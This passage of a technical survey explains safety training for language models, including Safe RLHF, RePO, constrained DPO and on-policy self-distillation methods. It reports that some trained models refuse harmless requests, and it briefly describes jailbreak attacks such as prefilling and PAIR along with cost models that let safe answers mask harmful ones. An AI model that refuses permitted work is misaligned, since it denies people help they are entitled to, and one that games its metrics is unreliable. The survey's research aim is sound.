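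A developer who had known the weight 0.65 in advance could have trained on the single reward r − 0.65c and reached the same policy. In theory, then, a fixed weight can produce any policy that the constraint can. The constraint's advantage is that the developer chooses a limit on cost and training adjusts the weight to meet it. If the reward model's scores were twice as large, a fixed weight of 0.65 would leave A at about 75%, whereas an adjustable λ would settle near 1.21 and bring A back to 50%.

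### The Beaver experiment

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters that had gone through SFT on 52,000 examples. It gave harmful answers to about half of their evaluation prompts. They trained it in three rounds and called the results Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

In each round, the current model generated three to six answers per prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and the team fitted new reward and cost models before training the policy. From the second round on, researchers also tried to draw harmful answers from the current model and added the prompts that succeeded to the data. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

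Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's answers harmful and 2.5% of Beaver-v3's. Human raters and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness (Elo) | Gain in harmlessness (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | +364 | +238 |
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |

On this scale, a lead of 240 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons, and a lead of 364 to about 89%.

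The paper compared Safe RLHF with fixed weighting by training on r − νc for seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4, very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the middle values, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. Some fixed weight should have the same optimum as the constrained problem, so this difference must come from the training process or from values of ν that the experiment skipped. The rescaling by 1 + λ may have contributed, since the fixed-weight formula omits it.

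These results are from 2023 and cover only single-turn conversations with a small model that had little previous safety training. The team also used its own evaluation prompts, some of which came from the same attacks that supplied training data. A current model already refuses most plainly harmful requests, so the same procedure would improve it far less.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

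*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

More negative scores on safe answers make the problem worse. In the drain example, suppose the cost model scores the refusal at −3 instead of −1. The average cost then reaches zero at a λ of only 0.32, where the policy gives A 62% of the time, B 26% and C 12%. A is as harmful as before, but each refusal now offsets three harmful answers in the average.

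With the original costs, tightening the limit to −0.8 would reduce A to 10%, and tightening it to −0.98 would reduce it to 1%. Dai and colleagues used −3 in their last two rounds, which may be one reason Beaver-v3 gave so few harmful answers. But the share of harmful answers that a given limit allows depends on the spread of the cost model's scores, so the developer has to measure that share separately.

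### Penalising only harmful answers

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, removes the credit for safe answers. It replaces the cost c with max(c, 0), which is zero for every safe answer:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ E[max(c(y), 0)].

The average of max(c, 0) is zero only if the policy never gives a harmful answer. λ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful answer, up to a cap set by the developer, and never falls. In the drain example, reducing A to 1% requires a λ of about 5.9, and the policy then gives B 80% of the time and C 20%. A refusal gets no extra reward for being safer than necessary, so the rewards for safe answers differ only by helpfulness.

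The comparison below uses the cost model from the first Beaver round for the first two measures. It uses GPT-4 for the last measure, mostly on different prompts.

| Model | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
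| Llama-3.2-3B after SFT | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show offsetting in real models. Both averages are far below zero, yet 9% and 23% of the answers are harmful according to the same cost model. RePO does better on every measure, and its average reward was higher than Safe RLHF's on both models. However, RePO was trained against the cost model that produced the first two columns, so the GPT-4 figures are the better test. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues also compared RePO with the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. That model came from a different training run, so the Llama comparison is cleaner.

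### A statistical guarantee on the average

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples during training, so the final model may exceed the limit by chance. High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), adds a safety margin and a final test. During training, the limit applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Afterwards, the model answers prompts kept out of training, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

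The developer chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of releasing a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, no released model exceeded the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in about 4% of such experiments, so the result supports the guarantee, but only narrowly. In single runs on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

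The guarantee covers only the average. With 1,000 test answers and δ = 0.1, the bound in the drain example is about 0.04 above the measured average, so a policy that gave the harmful answer 47% of the time in the test would pass. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test set.

HC-RLHF also drops the two label terms from the cost model's loss and trains it on rankings alone, so the data no longer sets zero as the border between safe and harmful. The test can confirm that the average score is below the limit, but it is no longer clear how much harm that limit allows.

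### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the adjustable λ because it makes training unstable, and because its guarantees hold only for an average over training steps. They fix λ in advance and apply the penalty only when the average cost is above the limit:

maximise E[r(y)] − λ max( E[c(y)] − b, 0 ), with the usual KL penalty.

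They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For rewards of up to 2 and an excess of at most 0.1, λ must be at least 20. This is much higher than the drain example needs, since any fixed λ above 0.65 gives the same probabilities as Safe RLHF (0.50, 0.40 and 0.10). The harmful answer stays at 50% because this method, unlike RePO, takes the average before it discards negative values.

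Pandit and colleagues' change to the cost model probably matters more. They first object that comparisons can outweigh the labels in the original model. When raters compare two safe answers, the loss pushes up the cost of the less safe one, and k answers produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. Dai and colleagues' published loss does not have this imbalance, because it repeats an answer's label in every pair containing it, so five answers give 10 comparisons and 20 label terms. If each answer had an independent score and the rankings agreed with the labels, no safe answer would end up with a cost above zero.

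Their second objection, that the trained cost model reacts to alarming words, has better support. The model scored one answer as unsafe even though it told a novelist's character to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. On 1,000 of Safe RLHF's answers, it marked only 94 as safe. Pandit and colleagues' replacement, a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, marked 786 as safe, and human reviewers confirmed 714 of these. The prompts came from their own dataset, which favours their classifier, but the original cost model also did very badly on XSTest, a public benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words.

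The classifier's scores range from 0 to 1. Because a safe answer cannot score below 0, there is a limit to how much safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If the average score is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can score above 0.5.

Human judges compared the new model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They rated the new model's answer less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, and more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. The experiment changed both the penalty and the cost model, so it is unclear which change helped. It also doesn't resolve the conflict with Dai and colleagues, who found that a classifier did worse than their cost model, though they used different training data and an adjustable λ.

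### Constraints without online reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF is usually a form of online RLHF, but the constraint itself doesn't depend on that. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, get the same optimum from two applications of DPO. The first trains a model, π_r, on the helpfulness pairs. The second trains the final policy on the harm pairs, and after the reference model cancels, its loss is

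L(π) = −log σ( (β/λ) [ log(π(y_l)/π_r(y_l)) − log(π(y_h)/π_r(y_h)) ] ).

This is the ordinary DPO loss with the safer answer as the chosen answer, π_r as the reference model, and β/λ in place of β. In the drain example, π_r gives A about 4.5 times as often as B. With λ = 0.65, the cost difference of 2 lowers the logarithm of that ratio by 1.3, so the ratio falls to about 1.25, as in the constrained policy above.

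Primal-dual DPO needs two trained models, whereas Safe RLHF needs three (a policy, a reward model and a cost model), and training with a fixed λ fits on a single 96 GB processor. However, it cannot set λ from the pairs alone, because rankings of harm don't show whether the policy meets the limit. The full algorithm therefore samples new answers from the policy and asks people, several times per answer, whether each one is safe. Du and colleagues found this too expensive in practice, so they either fixed λ at a value from 1 to 4 or updated it with the cost model that Dai and colleagues had released. The method's guarantees also depend on coverage, as DPO's do.

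On test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, Beaver-v3 still scored higher than every version of primal-dual DPO. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, primal-dual DPO scored highest. The scores came from the first round's Beaver reward and cost models, which may have favoured Beaver-v3.

SafeDPO, a 2025 method by Geon-Hyeong Kim and others, is simpler still and trains only one model. As Du and colleagues describe it, SafeDPO swaps the labels of any pair in which raters preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, and then runs DPO. In the drain example, B and C would always be preferred to A, however helpful raters found each answer. The loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero, so the target is a policy that never gives the harmful answer, and safe answers cannot offset a harmful one.

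SafeDPO's swap discards information about how harmful an answer is, and the developer can't set a limit on average harm. As in ordinary DPO, probability can also shift to answers outside the dataset. Du and colleagues found that SafeDPO did significantly worse than their own method.

Developers can apply the constraint without training the policy. Chittepu and colleagues (2026) sample answers from a frozen model on a small set of prompts, score them with existing reward and cost models, and use binary search to find λ. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes several answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc. The results came close to those of fine-tuned direct methods. However, the limit again applies only to the average, and every reply requires generating and scoring several answers.

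## On-policy distillation: matching a teacher on the student's own answers

Safe RLHF relies on raters who judge answers for helpfulness and harm. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and is trained to match the teacher's probability for each token. The result therefore depends on how good the teacher's predictions are on text the student wrote.

### The signal for each token

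The objective is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, π_T, which averages over the student's own answers:

KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[ log π(y) − log π_T(y) ].

Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the teacher can compute all of its terms in one pass over the finished answer.

The student's parameters affect this average in two ways, through the answers that the student samples and through log π(y) inside the bracket. The second effect adds E[∇log π(y)] to the gradient, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. This leaves

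∇KL(π ‖ π_T) = −E[ (log π_T(y) − log π(y)) ∇log π(y) ].

Training moves against this gradient, so the update is the one from online RLHF with log π_T(y) − log π(y) in place of the reward. Each token contributes its own signal,

s_t = log π_T(y_t) − log π(y_t),

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and on what the student has written so far. The signal is positive if the teacher would have been more likely than the student to write that token, and negative if it would have been less likely.

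In the drain example, we treat each answer as one token and assume the teacher assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The teacher therefore usually gives B, the full instructions with precautions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Teacher | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Signal | −1.61 | +0.98 | −0.69 |
| Signal minus the average signal | −0.96 | +1.63 | −0.04 |
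| Student after one step of size 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The average signal is −0.65, which is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. C's signal is negative but close to the average, so C's probability hardly changes in the first step, although it must eventually fall to 0.10. The first step lowers the KL divergence from 0.65 to about 0.25. When the student matches the teacher, every signal is zero.

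Each token in an answer affects the text that follows, so the exact gradient for a token uses its own signal plus those of all later tokens. This makes the updates noisy for long answers, and many implementations use only the token's own signal. Matching the teacher exactly is a solution under both versions, but a student that cannot do so may learn different output probabilities depending on which version is used.

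A negative signal also lowers one token's probability without indicating which token would be better. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities, as in the squeezing effect. If the student writes A, one step of size 1 on that sample gives probabilities of about 0.23, 0.49 and 0.28. C has risen, even though the teacher gives it half the probability that the student did at the start. Over many samples this evens out, because C gets its own negative signal whenever the student writes it.

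The signal from sampled tokens evens out slowly if the student almost never writes the answer the teacher prefers. Suppose the teacher prefers B, but the student gives A 60% of the time, B 0.1% and C 39.9%. The average push on B's score is only about 0.008. With forward KL on the same student text, the push on each answer is the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is about 0.8 for B. Forward KL requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student did not write. Storing them for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of space, so many methods keep only the most likely tokens. AOPD, a method Song and Zheng describe, adds the teacher's top alternatives only where the sampled token's signal is zero or negative.

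### From imitation learning to current training recipes

Song and Zheng trace the idea of correcting a student on its own text to DAgger, a 2011 method from robotics and control in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. A learner with a small error rate ε in the expert's situations can, in the worst case, build up a total error of order εT² over T steps. Labeling the learner's situations makes this total grow more slowly with T, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, a condition that matters a great deal for safety.

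Two papers published in 2024 brought the idea to language models. MiniLLM used policy gradients to minimise the reverse KL over whole answers. GKD compared the student's and teacher's next-token distributions, and varied both the divergence and the share of answers that the student wrote. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026), Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post then popularised the version that treats the log-ratio of each sampled token as a reward.

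According to Zhang's summary of model developers' technical reports, the uses of on-policy distillation include transferring ability from a strong model to a weak one, merging several specialist models into one, and keeping later training stages from undoing earlier ones. A developer who trains separate models for coding, mathematics and chat can therefore merge them in a final distillation stage that uses no preference data, even if the teachers went through RLHF.

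### When distillation is the same problem as online RLHF

In the first section, the RLHF objective reduced to J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π∗), where π∗ is its optimum for the reward r. If the teacher is that optimum, putting π_T in the place of π∗ and rearranging gives

KL(π ‖ π_T) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z.

Any change that brings the student closer to this teacher therefore raises J, so the student closest to the teacher also has the highest J. This remains true even if the student is too limited to match the teacher exactly, a case in which DPO can do worse than RLHF.

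The original rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 give a teacher with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. If the student starts at the reference model, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0 − 1.3 + 1.55 = 0.25. The first signals are 0.45 for A, −0.55 for B and −1.55 for C. Subtracting their average leaves +0.70, −0.30 and −1.30, which are the same as the advantages in the first update of online RLHF.

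The two methods still differ in practice, because a reward model usually scores an answer once, at the end, whereas the teacher provides a signal at every token. But someone has to train the teacher first, so distilling from an RLHF model depends on preference data collected at that earlier stage.

Other teachers correspond to an implied reward of β log(π_T(y)/π_ref(y)), as the first section explained for β = 1. With β = 1, the teacher that prefers B has an implied reward for B that is 2.59 higher than for A. Raters with those rewards would choose B over A 93% of the time. The implied reward describes only how the teacher behaves, so raters may not have ever expressed that preference.

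The student therefore copies the teacher's faults. In the over-optimisation example, training with β = 0.5 produced a policy that gave D, the long and useless list of products, 85% of the time. A student distilled from that policy would be trained towards the same 85%. Its loss would fall smoothly to zero, and the developer would have no separate reward score to compare with human judgements.

### A model as its own teacher

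On-policy distillation doesn't require a stronger model. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt or a safety policy. The student answers without this text and learns to behave as if the text were in its prompt.

A model that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 might shift to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 when its prompt includes an instruction to add precautions to any advice about chemicals. If the model with this prompt is the teacher, the signals measure how much the instruction raises or lowers the probability of each answer. The written policy replaces the raters' comparisons used in RLHF.

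The method can only transfer changes that the instruction causes. If the instruction has no effect on the model, teacher and student agree and the signals are close to zero. If the model applies the instruction too broadly and refuses everything to do with chemicals, the student learns to refuse too. Several safety studies from 2026 encountered both problems.

### Choosing guidance that changes the answers

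Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning, an effect known as the "safety tax". *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPSA, a method meant to reduce this effect. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, and its guidance encourages refusal on harmful prompts and helpful answers on harmless ones. The training loss is an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, computed on the student's own answers.

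To choose the refusal guidance, Fu and colleagues compared 30 versions by their *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts on which the guidance turns the model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three versions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. Three versions are too few to establish how closely flip rate and harmful answers are related, but measuring the flip rate takes little compute because it requires no training.

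The main comparison is with ThinkSafe, which also trains the model on its own text. In ThinkSafe, the model answers harmful prompts under an instruction to refuse, a classifier removes the unsafe answers, and the model is trained on the rest with SFT. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests. The reasoning score is the average over five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

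| Model | Safety before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

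OPSA scored higher on every model, by an average of 4.0 points in safety and 3.0 in reasoning. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to training on fresh student answers. However, ThinkSafe learns from one recorded token at each position while OPSA learns from the teacher's whole distribution, so the experiment changes two things at once.

The gains also varied by type of attack. Against prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, OPSA lowered the attack's success rate on every model, for example from 14.3% to 3.6% on R1-Distill-1.5B. This fits the finding that the teacher's corrections were largest in the first ten tokens, where the model starts to comply or refuse. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

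A later paper, *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reran both methods on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and a 7B R1 model. OPSA again produced the safer model each time, but it refused harmless requests two to four times as often as ThinkSafe, and its reasoning score was slightly lower on two of the three models. *EOPSA* promotes a competing method and uses partly different benchmarks. Even so, OPSA's safety gain over ThinkSafe looks better supported than the claim that it comes without extra refusals.

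### Guidance that makes every answer cautious

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found more serious damage in models that handle images as well as text. They put a written set of safety principles, or "constitution", in the teacher's prompt and minimised the reverse KL. On BeaverTails-V, a safety benchmark with images, judges preferred the trained Qwen3-VL-4B to the original in 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness.

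After training, the student's answers were short and formulaic. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods, explained why animal-welfare groups condemn them and referred to the image, whereas the trained student opened with a refusal. The student's answers shared very few words with the constitution given to the teacher as extra text, so it was not simply repeating that text.

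The constitution had already made the teacher's answers shorter and more cautious, and Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL then strengthened the effect. Their model of the teacher has the same form as the tilted policy in the RLHF identity, with a penalty for unsafe content in place of the reward. A constitution mostly describes what to avoid, so the penalty makes unsafe answers less likely without specifying what a good answer is. If caution and brevity tend to go together in the model's internal representation, the penalty also shortens harmless answers. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain preserved more helpfulness (45.9%) but almost eliminated the safety gain (50.8%).

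Their remedy, COPSD, trains the teacher before distillation. Part of the SFT data pairs the constitution with the model's original answers, so that the teacher learns to process the constitution without changing the style of its answers. The rest is safe answers from frontier models. The base model rewrites these in its own words, and Wen and colleagues sample the rewrites to match the original range of lengths. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The first two columns are win rates against the original model on BeaverTails-V, and MathVista tests mathematical reasoning with images.

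| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 74.8 |
| Distillation from an SFT teacher without the constitution | 62.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| Safe RLHF, adapted to images | 65.9 | 25.4 | 59.9 |
| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 72.7 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because its teacher learned from the same data with the constitution removed. The constitution seems to help once the teacher has learned to use it without becoming terse. The GRPO and Safe RLHF models did not have the frontier models' answers, so those rows do not isolate the effect of the training method.

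COPSD was also not the safest method on every test. On VLGuard, GRPO gave safe answers to 95.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 81.1% for COPSD, but GRPO complied with only 51.8% of safe requests, compared with 94.8% for COPSD. COPSD was also sensitive to how long its teacher was trained. Training the teacher for five epochs instead of two reduced COPSD's safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%.

### Training directly from a written policy

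A developer may need to enforce a new rule before anyone has collected examples of good behaviour under it. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the text of the policy alone. A strong model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The student answers these requests, and a teacher with the policy in its prompt supplies the reverse-KL signal.

Many of the generated requests turn out to be useless, either because the model already handles them safely or because they make little sense. Wu and colleagues therefore generate one answer with the policy and one without, and compute how much more likely the student finds its own answer:

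score = (average log-probability per token of the student's answer) − (the same average for the teacher's answer).

Training uses the requests with the highest scores. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Attack success is the average over four benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, compliance is the score on XSTest, and ability is the average over three benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics.

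| Method | Attack success (%) | Compliance (%) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| SFT on safe answers that follow the policy | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| GRPO with a policy-based reward model | 7.5 | 82.0 | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

PolicyAlign improved safety only slightly more than GRPO did. Its clearer benefit was fewer refusals of harmless requests. It also reduced harmful answers under policies for medicine, law and finance. On a test of financial knowledge, it kept the starting model's 42% accuracy, while SFT lowered it to 35%.

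PolicyAlign's success owes at least as much to its choice of requests as to distillation. With randomly selected requests, attacks succeeded about 26% of the time on WildJailbreak and 28% on Fortress, the two jailbreak benchmarks. Both rates are worse than those of SFT and GRPO. Filtering the requests reduced them to about 12% and 16%.

The trained student resists attacks much better than the original model does with the policy in its prompt, which is surprising if that model is the teacher. This may be partly because the teacher changes during training. After each step, its weights move 1% of the way toward the student's, so the policy is in the prompt of a model that is already somewhat safer.

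In the drain example, the instruction about precautions multiplied the relative weights of A, B and C by 0.2, 2.67 and 0.5. If it has the same effect again on a student that has already reached 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the new target is about 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02. Applying the instruction twice is equivalent to halving β. PolicyAlign's teacher moves much less, because the original parameters still make up about 60% of the average after the 50 training steps. But with any moving teacher, the student isn't optimising a single fixed reward, so the identity with RLHF holds only for one step at a time.

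### Students that stop learning

Sometimes the student stops improving while it still differs substantially from the teacher. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three students learned coding or mathematics from seven teachers. Two teachers were copies of their students trained further with reinforcement learning, and five were larger models. After 200 updates, the loss had fallen by an average of 96.2% with the copies and 25.1% with the larger models.

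Qwen3-4B's initial loss was similar with both kinds of teacher, at 0.120 with a copy of itself trained with RL and 0.136 with Qwen3-14B. But training closed 77% of the gap in coding accuracy to the RL-trained copy and only 13% of the gap to Qwen3-14B. A larger initial loss was not the obstacle in mathematics either, since the highest, 0.455, was with a teacher trained from the student itself and fell to 0.017.

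To see how the loss can stall, Zhao and colleagues split its gradient into two parts. One part, g, changes the student's predictions on the text it currently writes. The other, h, accounts for the fact that a changed student writes different text. Their training follows only g. For very small steps, the loss L then changes at the rate

dL/dt = −2μ(1 + α)L, where μ = ‖g‖²/(2L) and α = ⟨h, g⟩/‖g‖².

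Progress stops if g becomes very weak compared with the remaining loss. It also stops if α falls to −1, meaning each improvement on the current text shifts the student's output to new text where it differs from the teacher just as much. With the larger teachers, the estimate of μ from the training logs fell roughly tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. The estimate includes sampling noise, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim to know why the gradient weakens.

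Three possible fixes did not help. For one student, comparing all tokens instead of only the 16 most likely made little difference, as did sampling eight answers per prompt instead of one. In both cases where Zhao and colleagues ran SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation, final accuracy was slightly lower than without it.

A teacher can still be useful when the loss stalls. The largest accuracy gain in the study, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though the student closed less than half of the gap to it. But the closest real counterpart to the teacher in the RLHF identity is a copy of the student trained with reinforcement learning. The student has a good chance of matching this copy because they share an architecture and starting point. With a larger teacher that has a different training history, the identity still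 describes the objective, but training may stop well short of the optimum.

### Bad beginnings and borrowed style

The teacher in safety distillation has to continue text that the student began. If the student has already written several steps of a harmful answer, even a teacher with strict guidance may assign the next step a high probability and so reward it. Liu and colleagues measured this with a *teacher rescue rate*, the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge rates safe when the student writes the first part and the teacher finishes. Early in training, this rate dropped sharply as the student's part grew longer.

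Longer student answers can therefore make training worse. When Liu and colleagues limited the length of Qwen3-1.7B's answers during training, the average rate of safe answers afterward was 80.3% with a limit of 32 tokens, 85.1% with 512 and 82.8% with 1,024. Starting at 128 tokens and raising the limit once the teacher could rescue at least 75% of longer answers gave 86.1%.

The guidance also changes how the teacher writes, and the loss does not distinguish a safer answer from a differently worded one. In their analysis, about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, and 71% of those tokens had no apparent connection with safety. They included punctuation, common words and substitutions that left the meaning of the answer unchanged. Their method, EOPSA, trains only on tokens that signal a turn toward refusal, a check for risk or a warning about harm. On Qwen3-1.7B, it used about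 7 tokens per answer, compared with almost 800 for OPSA, and scored higher on both safety (91.2 against 88.7) and reasoning (61.7 against 59.9).

The distinction between safety and style is less clear in one of their own experiments, where they trained a separate model on each category of token. Training only on punctuation and common words, fewer than two tokens per answer, still raised the safety score from 54.4 to 75.6. Tokens that seem purely stylistic must therefore carry some of the safety signal, perhaps because the way an answer begins affects whether the model goes on to comply. Fu and colleagues likewise found some of the largest corrections on formatting marks that typically open a compliant answer.

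*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts training even further. It creates the teacher by adding a fixed "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations, which makes it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The student trains on just 100 harmful requests, and the loss includes only the 50 tokens most closely associated with refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced the average attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.5% and left average ability about the same. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.5%.

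Leaving tokens out also changes which student probabilities minimize the loss, because a sum over part of the vocabulary is not a true KL divergence. Each term has the form p log(p/q), where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's, and is lowest when p equals q/e. SafeSteer's loss is therefore lowest when the student gives each of the 50 tokens about 37% of the teacher's probability, so even a perfectly trained student would be less likely to refuse than its teacher.

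## What it means to attribute a change to the preference stage

SafeSteer made one model much safer and barely changed another. To say what the preference stage did in either case, we need to know how the same model would have answered without that stage.

### The effect as a difference between two models

Let X be a measurable property of a model's outputs, such as how often it refuses. The effect of the preference stage on X is a counterfactual difference:

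effect = (X for the model after the stage) − (X for the same model without the stage).

If training ends with the preference stage, the second model is the checkpoint saved just before it. If more training follows, the second model has to skip the preference stage but go through the later training, because later training can change which model does better. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled small models on an arithmetic puzzle, and the students that had trained on their own answers did better on a harder version. After 300 steps of RLVR on a harder version, however, the best results came from students that had trained on the teacher's answers.

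The table shows how far the training runs from earlier sections moved the probability of each answer in the drain example.

| Training | A (no precautions) | B (precautions) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online RLHF, correct rewards | +0.28 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Online RLHF, reward model overrates refusals | −0.07 | −0.20 | +0.27 |
| DPO on pairs of A and B | +0.18 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Safe RLHF with a limit of zero | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
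| On-policy distillation from a teacher that prefers B | −0.40 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The risky answer becomes more common in two cases, less common in two, and stays the same in one.

### Comparing released checkpoints

Some developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, so researchers can measure the difference between stages without training anything. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), for example, uses the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 7B. Subtracting the SFT version's results from the DPO version's gives the effect of the DPO stage as the developers ran it, with their pairs, learning rate and β. This difference does not show what DPO would do with other pairs, or what another method would do with the same pairs.

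Two preference stages can differ in their loss, the source of their answers, their labels or teacher, their starting checkpoint, β, the learning rate and the length of training. Published comparisons often change several of these at once, and each can alter the result.

The starting checkpoint had a large effect in the SafeSteer experiments. Li and colleagues trained four models with DPO on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety pairs. The average attack success rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 5.3% to 4.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. It rose from 4.6% to 8.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.8% to 15.8% for Llama-3-8B.

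Some recipes also put a round of SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that without this round, DPO learned slowly from other models' answers. Crediting DPO with the whole improvement then counts the effect of SFT as part of the effect of DPO. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) controls for this with a second model trained with SFT on exactly the answers that DPO used as chosen answers. The DPO model did better, so the contrast with the rejected answers must have helped.

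The same β can also have different effects in different methods. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested DPO and GRPO with β at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At low β, DPO tended to break the required output format, whereas GRPO received an immediate penalty for every format error. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), PPO learned only with β near zero, where the KL penalty had almost no effect.

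Training length affects comparisons between methods because methods stop improving at different times. Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five epochs of offline DPO on the first round's data. The offline run got worse after its first epoch, so the size of the gap between the two runs depends on when they are compared.

Labels are often the hardest part to match. On safety data, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) found that GRPO did worse than DPO-like methods and attributed this to GRPO's reliance on a learned reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues found no such disadvantage when a checker or a different reward model supplied the scores. Liu and colleagues gave their basic self-distillation baseline the same data and number of steps as their own method, EOPSA, but their GRPO baseline took its rewards from Llama Guard and GPT-4o. They ran OPSA with its own official settings,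 so their comparison of EOPSA with OPSA changes more than the choice of tokens.

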